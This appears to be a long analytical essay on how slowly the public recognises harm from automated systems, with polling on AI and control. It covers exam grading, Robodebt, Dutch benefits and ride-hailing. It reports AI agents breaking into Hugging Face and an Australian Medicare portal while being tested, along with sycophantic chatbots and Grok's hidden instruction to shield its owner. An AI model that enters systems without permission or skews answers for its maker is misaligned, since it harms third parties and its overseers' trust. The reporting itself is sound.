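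The Fox viewers went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and most of the effects had faded two months later. The result may differ from the one in Beijing because the Fox viewers had always had CNN on their televisions and had already decided against it. Residents who asked an agreeable assistant about their town might resemble the Beijing group if they had never thought of asking anyone else, or the Fox viewers if they preferred the assistant's answers.

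### What people can check for themselves

An AI assistant cannot persuade people who have just lost their jobs that they still have them. Governments that control the news have long had to work around this problem. A 2019 study by Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal found that Russia's largest state television channel did not censor bad economic news, presumably because viewers could compare its reports with their own wages and the prices in shops. The channel instead blamed bad news on foreign events and credited Russian officials with good news.

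An AI system could do the same with the bank. It could not hide the refusal from the applicant, but it could tell her that her income was too low or that new rules had made lending harder. She would know from experience that something was wrong, but not who or what was to blame. The people in Christiano's stories lose even this check once machines control everything that might report a failure. In the ordinary course of gradual disempowerment, though, people who were refused loans, evicted or dismissed would still know what had happened to them.

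Sometimes people can also check the excuse. In another study, Chen and Yang looked at survivors of the famine that killed tens of millions of Chinese people around 1960, which the government blamed on drought. Decades later, those who had gone hungry trusted their local government less, and the loss of trust was greater where rainfall had been normal and people could see for themselves that there was no drought. A refused applicant can't check the bank's reasons so easily, because they are inside its software. She would do better to compare her application with that of a neighbor who earns the same and was approved.

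Other people are therefore an important check. Residents who take their troubles to an assistant may mention them less at work, but families could still talk at dinner, and people who lose a job or a home usually tell someone.

Residents can also ask a different assistant, so competition should expose a bias that only one company has. If one chatbot praised a city's benefits system and another described a string of wrongful refusals, users who consulted both would know that something was wrong. Competition would do much less about a bias that all the companies share. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested came from American, Chinese and French developers, and on average they sided with the user far more often than people did. A user who switched from one such model to another would find that both agreed with her, and might take that as confirmation that she was right.

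### Asking an assistant about its owner

The most direct test would be to ask assistants how much power AI systems and their developers have, and compare their answers with those of independent experts. Researchers have come close to this test but have not run it. *DarkBench*, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, includes questions that test whether a chatbot favors its own developer's products, and some chatbots did. However, favoring a developer's product is much less serious than playing down the developer's influence over a government.

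In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, asked it who spread the most misinformation. Grok can display its reasoning, and some users saw there that it had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and they posted what they had found. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

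The attempt to protect Grok's owner failed within days and turned a minor embarrassment into a news story with someone to blame. Users were lucky that the bias was in a written instruction, which the chatbot could repeat. If a company trained the same preference into its system, there would be no instruction to find. The bias would show only in a pattern across many answers, and the company might not even have intended it.

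Researchers could look for that pattern by asking assistants from several companies the same questions. They could ask each one who could overrule the software in a hospital that used its developer's products, then ask about a hospital with identical arrangements that used a rival's. If an assistant described human oversight as firm in the first hospital and doubtful in the second, it would be favoring its maker. People would have to grade a good share of the answers themselves, since an AI grader from one of the same companies might have the same bias.

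## How long people took to recognize harm from automated systems

Long before chatbots supplied news and advice, automated systems lowered students' grades, flagged families for fraud and cut drivers' pay. Official inquiries have since reconstructed several of these cases, often from records the victims had never seen, and their findings show how many days or years passed between the first harm and its recognition. Recognition here means that national news coverage treated many separate complaints as one problem and named the system or agency behind it. Governments usually took longer to admit the harm, and even longer to repair it.

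### Four days in August

A-levels are the exams that decide most university places in England. On March 18, 2020, the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, said in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that students would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved.

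Each school proposed a grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject. In larger classes, Ofqual's model used the ranking but not the proposed grades. It predicted a spread of grades for the school from its results in the previous three years, adjusted the spread for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams, and dealt out the grades from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Take an invented class of 20 at a school where 10% of students usually got an A, 40% a B and 50% a C:

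20 × 0.1 = 2 As, 20 × 0.4 = 8 Bs, 20 × 0.5 = 10 Cs

If the teachers had proposed five As, the students they ranked third, fourth and fifth got Bs, however good their work was. In very small classes the model relied on the teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they have more small classes.

Ofqual had a reason to lower grades. Dickens reported in *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year* that teachers' A-level grades were about 12 percentage points above the previous year's results. He also reported that Ofqual would not reveal the full details of its model until results day, so students could not work out beforehand how it would affect them.

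The results came out on August 13. The model had lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The exams algorithm story is about more than just exams* quotes a BBC headline from that day, "Dreams ruined by an algorithm". Students protested outside the education department in London, and on August 17 the government gave in. Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

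The grades were an unusually clear example of what Walsh called a suddenly imposed grievance. Students opened their results on the same morning and could compare them with their classmates' results and with the grades that universities had asked for. They had a deadline, because university places were filling up. They also had reason to think protest would work, since Scotland's government had abandoned a similar scheme six days earlier. Unusually, the government could correct the harm almost at once, because it already had the teachers' grades on file.

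However, some students were wrong to think the algorithm had harmed them. Teachers had proposed generous grades, which these students would have missed in a real exam. Prime Minister Boris Johnson later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although his own government had told Ofqual to keep results close to those of earlier years.

### Letters that came one at a time

In July 2015 Australia's government began using tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt. Its central step was income averaging, which divided a person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight.

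Suppose that a student had no work for the first half of the year and claimed benefits, then found a job that paid $2,000 a fortnight and stopped claiming:

13 × $2,000 = $26,000 and $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000

She had truthfully reported earning nothing while she was on benefits. The averaged figures made it look as if she had hidden income of $1,000 every fortnight. The government asked her to explain the difference, which could mean finding payslips from several years before. If she did not reply or could not find the payslips, it could bill her for the benefits she had received.

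Each letter went to one person and concerned only that person's income. Someone who had worked irregular shifts five years earlier could easily believe she had filled in a form wrongly. The inquiry later found that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals", as quoted in Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, and people who feel that way are unlikely to discuss their debts with neighbors. One woman went to court in 2019 and had her debt wiped, but still did not know how or why the government had raised it, according to The New Daily (2023).

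The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people:

$750,000,000 ÷ 381,000 ≈ $1,970

A debt of about $2,000 is serious for someone on benefits, but a lawyer could easily cost more, so many people had a reason to pay even if they doubted the bill.

The first people to connect the cases were those whom many victims had asked for help. Wilkie (2023), in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, says he was among the first to raise the alarm, in 2016, after distressed constituents contacted him. As a member of parliament he has an interest in claiming credit, but an MP's office would plausibly see a pattern before any single constituent could. Journalists and community lawyers were hearing similar stories, and volunteers set up a website, #NotMyDebt, to collect them. The pattern had become easier to see in September 2016, when the government automated more of the process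 and went from sending about 20,000 letters a year to about 20,000 a week.

The Robodebt scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, about a year and a half after it began, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government kept using income averages as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the debts based on averages to zero. The Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023.

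Most of the long delay therefore came between recognizing the harm and remedying it. The public could see that people were receiving absurd bills, but the government insisted that the method was sound. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases while the scheme was still running. Those rulings were not published, and each one helped only the person who had appealed. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be legal, but the public did not see that advice for years either.

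### Parents who had made a small mistake

The Dutch government pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and corrects the amount later. For years, its tax authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the fees. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a self-learning model that Dutch officials used from 2013 to help choose which childcare benefit applications to check. The model gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but were not shown why a score was high, so they could not explain to a parent why she was under investigation.

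Software was only one cause of the scandal. Courts and politicians had also supported the harsh repayment rule. In the case that exposed the affair, a team of fraud investigators targeted an entire childcare agency in Eindhoven, and in 2014 they stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used it. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, noticed that many of its clients had lost their allowance at once. She took up their cases and collected documents that no single parent could have obtained.

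Most other victims had nobody in her position. Many had made the small mistake that the letter described, so they could blame themselves for the debt and not notice that it was unfairly large. Those who asked for their files sometimes received pages that the authority had largely blacked out. Parents from immigrant families faced officials who already suspected them of fraud, and could reasonably fear that complaining would make things worse.

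The national ombudsman criticized the treatment of the Eindhoven families in 2017. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL began covering the story in 2018, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding records. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The Eindhoven families waited about four years from injury to national recognition. Some other parents, in debt since the mid-2000s, waited more than ten. The authorities eventually recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims.

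If those 300 families the tax authority investigated had used 300 different agencies, González Pérez might never have seen a pattern. This is worrying because software that decides cases individually can treat thousands of people the same way without giving any two of them a reason to meet.

### Drivers who felt free

Unlike Robodebt's victims, who seldom dealt with the system that harmed them, drivers for companies such as Uber deal with an automated system all day. An app assigns their passengers, sets or suggests their prices and can remove them from the platform. Lindsey Cameron spent seven years studying such drivers for *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024). Earlier research on algorithmic management had led her to expect complaints about surveillance and standardized work, but many drivers told her that they liked the job and felt they had choices.

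She attributes this to how the app divides up the work. A driver decides when to log on, whether to accept a ride and whether to follow the suggested route. The company controls the options and each decision is narrow, but a driver makes dozens of these decisions in a shift. Some drivers mostly followed the app's suggestions and took pride in doing well by its standards. Others tried to outwit it, for example by declining rides in the hope of a better one. Both groups came to see themselves as skillful and kept working in ways that served the company.

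Cameron calls this consent and argues that it can hide the worse features of the job, such as unstable pay and having no say over the rules. Her finding supports the prediction that people may not object to close control if they still have enough small choices. It also resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people accept an algorithm more readily when they can slightly adjust its forecasts.

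Interviews with experienced drivers overrepresent those who like the system, because drivers who hate it can quit, and many do. The drivers may also be right that they have more freedom than they had under a human manager. A woman who can stop work at three o'clock to collect her son has gained some freedom, even if she cannot negotiate her fares.

Uber drivers have objected when the company changed something they could measure. Uber cut its prices in New York by about 15% in January 2016, and within days hundreds of drivers protested outside its local office. They knew what the same trip had paid the week before and who had changed it, and they could find one another at airports and in online groups. The city introduced a minimum pay rate three years later. In Britain, drivers led by Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar took Uber to court over their employment rights, and the Supreme Court ruled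 for them in 2021.

Deactivation, the industry's word for removing a driver from the app, has also brought drivers together. It is sudden, and the driver loses his income that day. In 2023 a court in Amsterdam heard a case brought by British and Portuguese drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. The court found that the decisions to remove several of them were essentially automated, with little more than symbolic human involvement. The drivers had recognized the harm immediately, but they needed a union and a court to find out how Uber had made the decisions.

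Changes in pay may be harder to notice under newer pay systems. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who had used data protection law to obtain their own records. After Uber introduced "dynamic" pay in 2023, in which an algorithm varies both the passenger's price and the driver's share, many drivers earned less per hour, and the company's typical share rose from about 25% to 29%. Uber disputed the findings. When every trip has its own price, a driver has no old rate to compare with the new one and can see the change only by pooling records with others. The British drivers did pool their records, and in October 2025 California gave more than 800,000 ride-hailing drivers the right to form a union. Drivers evidently wanted a say over their terms even though they were content with their daily choices.

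### Agents that entered other people's systems

In 2026, several AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) entered real computer systems without permission while their developers were training or testing them. These incidents are closer to a literal loss of control than a mistaken welfare bill is. Very few people felt any harm from them, so the public depended on someone to report them.

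OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, over the weekend of July 11. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day without realizing that its own agents had carried it out (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It made the connection on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its role the next day (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

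The public therefore learned of the break-in about five days after it began and of its source after ten. These delays may understate how hard the break-in was to recognize. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble but did not act on them in time to prevent the attack. The victim was also a technology company with its own security team, so it was better equipped than most to notice an intruder.

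The other case took much longer to recognize. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending entered a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's records. Nobody at the agency that runs the portal noticed.

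OpenAI found the intrusion on August 11, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). It told the agency on September 10, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of official emails and texts, reports that the agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and that the prime minister's office heard about it on September 19. The government told the public on September 24, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. Counted in days, the delay divides as follows:

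53 (intrusion to discovery) + 30 (discovery to email) + 14 (email to public announcement) = 97

The public might not have learned of either incident if the companies had kept quiet. Hugging Face's users might still have heard rumors, and it had reported the attack to the police, who might eventually have traced the agents to OpenAI. But for at least the first five days, people could reasonably have blamed a criminal gang or a foreign government.

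The Medicare intrusion would probably have stayed hidden. The government had no record of noticing it, and Australians who looked up a statistic on the portal would have seen nothing unusual. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI discovered it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of earlier training and testing. If Hugging Face had missed that attack or kept it private, people might never have looked for the June intrusion. The review also found activity on three other Australian government websites, although some of the material the agents took there appears to have been public.

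After OpenAI's email, officials also had control over the news. An internal briefing described the incident as low-impact. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Investigators often have good reasons to delay an announcement while they repair a system, and the government announced the breach within five days of the prime minister's office learning of it. Still, the public knows about these messages only because a senator asked for them and a minister released them in November.

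Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. That may soon change in Australia, where on November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. One recommendation was only to "consider" mandatory reporting, although news reports described it as settled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings. Better monitoring has apparently shortened the delay already, since an OpenAI executive told parliament that the company reported a later intrusion in New South Wales within 48 hours.

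A reporting rule would help only with incidents that a company detects. It would also do little to help the bank's customers, because a bank that buys approved software and stops overruling it has no incident to report.

### Why some cases took days and others years

| Case | Sudden? | Hit at once | Baseline people knew | Identifiable author | Time to public recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
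| English exam grades, 2020 | Yes | Students across the country | Predicted grades, university offers | Ofqual and ministers | Same day (reversed in 4 days) |
| Robodebt | For each person | About 20,000 letters a week from late 2016 | Old payslips, if kept | Government, but method obscure | About 1.5 years (averaging ended after more than 4) |
| Dutch childcare benefits | For each family | About 300 families in Eindhoven | Own paperwork, often with an error | Tax authority, but reasons hidden | About 4 years in Eindhoven, over 10 for some |
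| Drivers: everyday control | No | All drivers, gradually | None | The company, through an app | Many drivers did not object |
| Drivers: New York price cut, 2016 | Yes | All Uber drivers in the city | Last week's fares | Uber | Days |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | One company | Normal activity on its systems | Unknown at first | 5 days (10 for the author) |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Yes | One agency | None visible to the public | Unknown until OpenAI's email | 97 days |

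Neither Robodebt nor the Medicare intrusion was quickly recognized as harmful, even though a Robodebt letter could upset someone in an afternoon and the intrusion happened in a single morning. The students and the New York drivers, who recognized the harm sooner, were harmed not only suddenly but at the same time as people they already knew.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Robodebt reached about 400,000 people over four and a half years, or about 7,400 a month, in a country of roughly 25 million. If the debts had fallen at random, a person with 150 acquaintances could expect this many of them to receive one in the same month:

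150 × 7,400 ÷ 25,000,000 ≈ 0.04

If the lowered exam grades were spread evenly, a student in a class of 20 could expect about eight of them in the room. The figure for Robodebt is too low, because people on benefits tend to know others on benefits and because the number of letters rose sharply in late 2016. But the gap between the two cases is too large for these corrections to close, so a harm can affect more people in total and still leave most of them thinking they are alone.

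Having a baseline for comparison also seems to have helped people recognize harm, especially when somebody else had written it down. The students could point to a university's offer, while the Dutch parents had only their own files, which contained mistakes that seemed to support the government's case. Knowing who was responsible helped less than Gamson's theory might suggest. Every Robodebt letter came from the government, but many recipients did not know the accusation was false and still blamed themselves.

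The table's seven cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. The exam grades case had every condition that favors quick recognition, so it can't show which one mattered. A researcher could learn more by comparing people within a single case, for example by checking whether Robodebt victims challenged their debts more often in towns where many letters arrived in the same week.

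### Harms that never came to light

All these cases are known because somebody eventually recognized them. Cases that nobody recognized cannot appear in the table, so it makes recognition look faster and more reliable than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten automated systems have been harming people for 12 years. The public recognized four of them, after 0, 1.5, 4 and 10 years, and has not noticed the other six. A historian who knew only about the four would calculate an average of:

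(0 + 1.5 + 4 + 10) ÷ 4 ≈ 3.9 years

The average for all ten must be at least:

(15.5 + 6 × 12) ÷ 10 = 8.75 years

and it could be far higher, because nobody knows when, or whether, the public will notice the remaining six.

Some known cases nearly stayed hidden. From around 2000, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers because Horizon, its faulty accounting software, showed money missing from their branches. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven managers in 2009, and a judge confirmed the software's faults in 2019, but much of the public took notice only after a television drama in January 2024. By then, Alan Bates, a former branch manager, had persisted for two decades in finding other affected managers.

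The cases also come from rich democracies where lawyers could sue, reporters could publish and parliaments could demand documents. Most of the people investigating did not depend on the systems they were investigating. The cases don't show whether the pattern would have been easier to find, or an error in one system would have spread to the others, if AI had drafted the tribunal's rulings, sorted the MP's letters and summarized the ombudsman's files.

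The victims lost money, a university place or a job, and few became better off. These losses are much closer to absolute than to relative disempowerment. Cameron's contented drivers are the nearest match for people who lose influence while their lives stay pleasant, and theirs is the only case in the table without a clear date of recognition.

To find hidden cases, auditors could have people investigate a random sample of automated decisions on benefits or loans from scratch, then count how many of the wrongly treated had ever objected. If nearly all of them had, the quick recognition of harm from the exam grades would look typical. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal would look like rare cases in which the harm came to light if hardly any had.

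## What the public says about AI and control in 2026

Nobody has run such an audit, so opinion polls are the best evidence about people who have never complained. American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, soon after the public learned of the summer's break-ins and just before the congressional midterms. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling center AP-NORC from September 24 to 28. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

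In the same week, interviewers for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,202 adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In reply, 38% said "very" and 35% said "somewhat", and many headlines repeated the combined 73%. But the words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern, since a person might be somewhat concerned about a danger she thinks very unlikely. Stricter questions produced much lower figures. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction in an October poll for ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought extinction likely among the 3,008 registered voters whom The Argument, an online magazine,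 surveyed around the start of June.

More Americans are negative about AI than positive, however the question is worded. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random, and all five had this result. In the Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked this in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one.

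Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States had to compete with China.

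Concern is lower in many other countries. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, ranging from about half in the United States to 16% in South Korea. Australians seem closer to Americans. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), published by Safe AI Campaign, which campaigns for regulation, reports that almost two-thirds think AI is moving too fast. The report also states that "most" Australians say the risks outweigh the benefits, but its figure is 46%. Australians' main concerns were jobs, privacy and crime.

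### Control over one's own life

These questions are mostly about the country or humanity, but a grievance about lost control would be more likely to show up in what people say about their own lives. In August 2024, about six in ten American adults told Pew they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 55% wanted more control. AI experts whom Pew surveyed separately were about as likely to want more, so the wish is not only due to unfamiliarity with the technology.

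These people lacked something and wanted it, as Runciman's definition of relative deprivation requires. But Pew's figures do not show whether they had ever had more control or thought they could get it. The figures also cover very different complaints. One person might have been thinking of AI summaries she could not switch off on her phone, and another of a bank that would no longer listen to him.

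In the October poll, 62% of adults saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed, and people under 50 were more worried than older people. But this is a fear of personal dependence. Someone who can't plan a holiday without an AI assistant may still have as much say over her town council as before. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports a result closer to loss of control in the wider sense. In that August 2025 poll, 67% agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control.

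The October poll also offers limited evidence about comfortable people. In it, 57% of adults said AI was bad for society, and 50% said it was good for them personally. Those shares total 107%, so at least 7% of adults must hold both views, and the true figure could be much higher. Some people evidently object to AI even though they think they benefit from it. The poll had no question about what they objected to, and they may have been thinking of other people's jobs.

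### Whether concern amounts to a grievance

A worry about the future is not yet a grievance, but many Americans already suspect AI companies' motives. In May, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults why these companies encourage people to use AI. Big majorities said the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers (CBS News, 2026). Smaller majorities also said they wanted medical advances. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An injustice frame of the kind Gamson described would therefore have AI companies and their leaders as a target.

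The harm is the weakest part. Each of the main answers supplies one or two parts of a grievance, but none clearly supplies all three:

| Answer | Present harm | Judged wrong | Someone responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (64%) | None mentioned | Yes | No |
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (73%) | No, a future one | Implied | "Future AI systems" |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI (62%) | No, a future one | Implied | No |
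| AI is bad for society (57%) | Perhaps, but unspecified | Yes | Only "AI" |
| Little or no trust in leaders of AI companies (74%) | None mentioned | Yes | Company leaders |

Some people must hold several of these opinions at once. If the October and September polls describe the same public, the share who both think AI bad for society and distrust the companies' leaders is at least:

57 + 74 − 100 = 31%

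That is a large group, but its members may not connect the two opinions. A father might think AI is bad for society because his son uses it to cheat at school, and distrust the companies' leaders because they are rich.

The clearest present harm in the polls is insecurity about work. In June, after several large companies had announced AI-related job cuts, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). That fear is a harm now, even if no layoff follows. But people could fear losing a livelihood without caring who makes society's decisions.

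Interviews show more of how people reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* includes comments that Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, made to AP reporters. Although she uses AI to write assignments, she complained that the president was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted, and that Democrats would probably do no better. She has noticed a problem, thinks it is wrong and blames particular people for it. Because her complaint is about a failure to control AI companies, it is closer to a grievance about control than anything in the table.

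Pollsters could directly measure whether people recognize a loss of control to AI as a grievance by asking each respondent three questions: whether a computer had made an important decision about them in the past year that they could not get anyone to reconsider, whether that was wrong, and who was responsible. Respondents should answer the last question in their own words, because a list of options would suggest whom to blame.

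### Concern without priority

Very few Americans treat AI as an important political issue. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put it among their top two issues, and 25% thought human extinction from AI likely but left it out of their top two. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, the share who did not make AI a priority was therefore:

25 ÷ 27 ≈ 93%

The figures also imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. Another 4% put AI in their top two but did not think extinction likely, so most voters who prioritized AI seem to have done so for other reasons.

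Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) collects similar figures from the autumn. In an October *New York Times*/Siena poll, fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. The subject ranked tenth of 11 issues in a Gallup poll, ahead of only climate change. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, so it has a reason to stress these numbers. But it also reports exit polls in which 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

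Both results can be true because the questions differ. A voter who has to name one issue will probably choose the price of food. If a pollster asks her about each issue on a list separately, she can call food, corruption and AI all major factors. Asking for a single issue shows what would decide most votes, and by that measure AI decided very few. Asking about each issue shows that voters had heard of AI as an issue and that a candidate could expect them to care about it.

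People gave AI low priority, but they cared about more than money. CBS News (2026) found that voters in the midterms ranked the economy first and the state of democracy second. Many Americans thus put a complaint about how the country is governed ahead of most material concerns. They did not yet see AI as part of that complaint, though a campaign might persuade them to.

### Data centers

Opposition to data centers, the most developed complaint about AI in American politics, comes much closer to a full grievance. In the October poll, about two-thirds of adults opposed new data centers in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own community. CBS News exit polls found big majorities against a local data center nationally and in every state with a close Senate race (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, but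 most Republicans did not want a data center nearby either. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made the issue central to their campaigns.

People who live next to a data center may already be paying more for power, and people who live next to a proposed site can foresee its effects. They can also name the company that wants to build it and the officials who might approve it. Snow's theory of disrupted routines would predict anger at data centers, since a large, noisy building nearby is harder to ignore than new software at the bank.

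Opponents of data centers most often cite concerns about resources. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed a data center in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). CBS News polling earlier in the year also found that the opposition came from concerns about the environment and resources. Control over AI is not among these leading reasons.

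Opinions of AI may also play a part in opposition to data centers. In the exit polls, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. If voters were considering only electricity and water, their opinion of AI should make little difference. People may oppose a data center because they already dislike AI, or they may have come to dislike AI because of the data center. Party loyalty could also explain some of the pattern, because Democrats are more negative about both.

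The ballot measures were partly about local control. Voters approved 21 restrictions on data centers in Ohio alone, and such measures nearly always passed across the country. Some banned data centers, and others required local approval before construction. Requiring approval gives residents a say over land, water and power lines, but not over the software in their hospital. The Cato Institute notes that Google is expanding its data centers in Malaysia. Software running on another continent could therefore still decide loan applications in a town that kept out every data center.

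### Seeing a loss and doing nothing

Many people may object to AI but do little to oppose it because they think nothing can be done. *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), by the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, described this attitude toward online privacy. Digitally resigned people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They keep using the services, and companies like to cite that use as evidence of consent.

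Draper and Turow argued that companies encourage this resignation by writing privacy policies that few people can follow, giving intrusive practices friendly names and offering settings that change little. People who try to protect themselves find the effort confusing and pointless, and give up. Draper and Turow see resignation as a reasonable response to a situation that companies designed.

The idea grew out of a 2015 survey of 1,506 American internet users by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper. In it, 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% had come to accept that they had little. The researchers classed the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned. If the two answers had nothing to do with each other, one would expect:

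0.84 × 0.65 ≈ 55%

The overlap is therefore barely larger than chance would produce. It shows that both attitudes are common and that the same person can hold both, but not that people give up because they want control and fail to get it. People who knew more about how marketers used their data were more likely to be resigned. This result is more telling, because if ignorance had caused the inaction, the best-informed people should have been the least resigned.

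Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom AP interviewed for the same story as Stewart, sounds resigned about AI. He expects self-driving trucks to take his job and brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he said. "It's going to evolve." Stewart wants the government to regulate AI companies, but Theusch talks about AI almost as if no one were responsible for it. He may not have a grievance at all, because resignation can keep people from blaming anyone as well as from making a claim.

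The polls suggest why people might feel this way. In AP-NORC's survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. In the CBS News poll from May, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. Protests have been small relative to public concern. A photograph with the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before the council's October hearing on AI safety.

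Resignation is hard to tell apart from low priority. A nurse who worries about AI but thinks more about her rent has not given up, but she would tell a pollster she is concerned and then do nothing, just as a resigned person would. The best clue is what people do when acting becomes easy. Gaventa interpreted the Clear Fork Valley the same way. Ohio's voters could restrict data centers just by marking a ballot, and they did so in place after place. That suggests they would have objected earlier if they had been given an easy and effective way to do it. But organizers presumably chose places where they expected to win, and a data center is easier to stop than a technology.

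Resignation might also turn into contentment. If people respond to AI as they did to the speed limit in Laurin and colleagues' experiment, their dislike should fade as the technology comes to seem inevitable. So far it has not. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's March release in the same series, found that Americans were using AI more but viewing it more negatively. Pew's surveys also show concern growing since 2021. But five years may be too short for people to adapt, and many probably still think governments could slow AI down.

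### How much the incidents changed

The summer's incidents seem to have affected opinion less than the news coverage might suggest. In February, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 63% of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to about 75%, so the comparison gives no sign of a rise.

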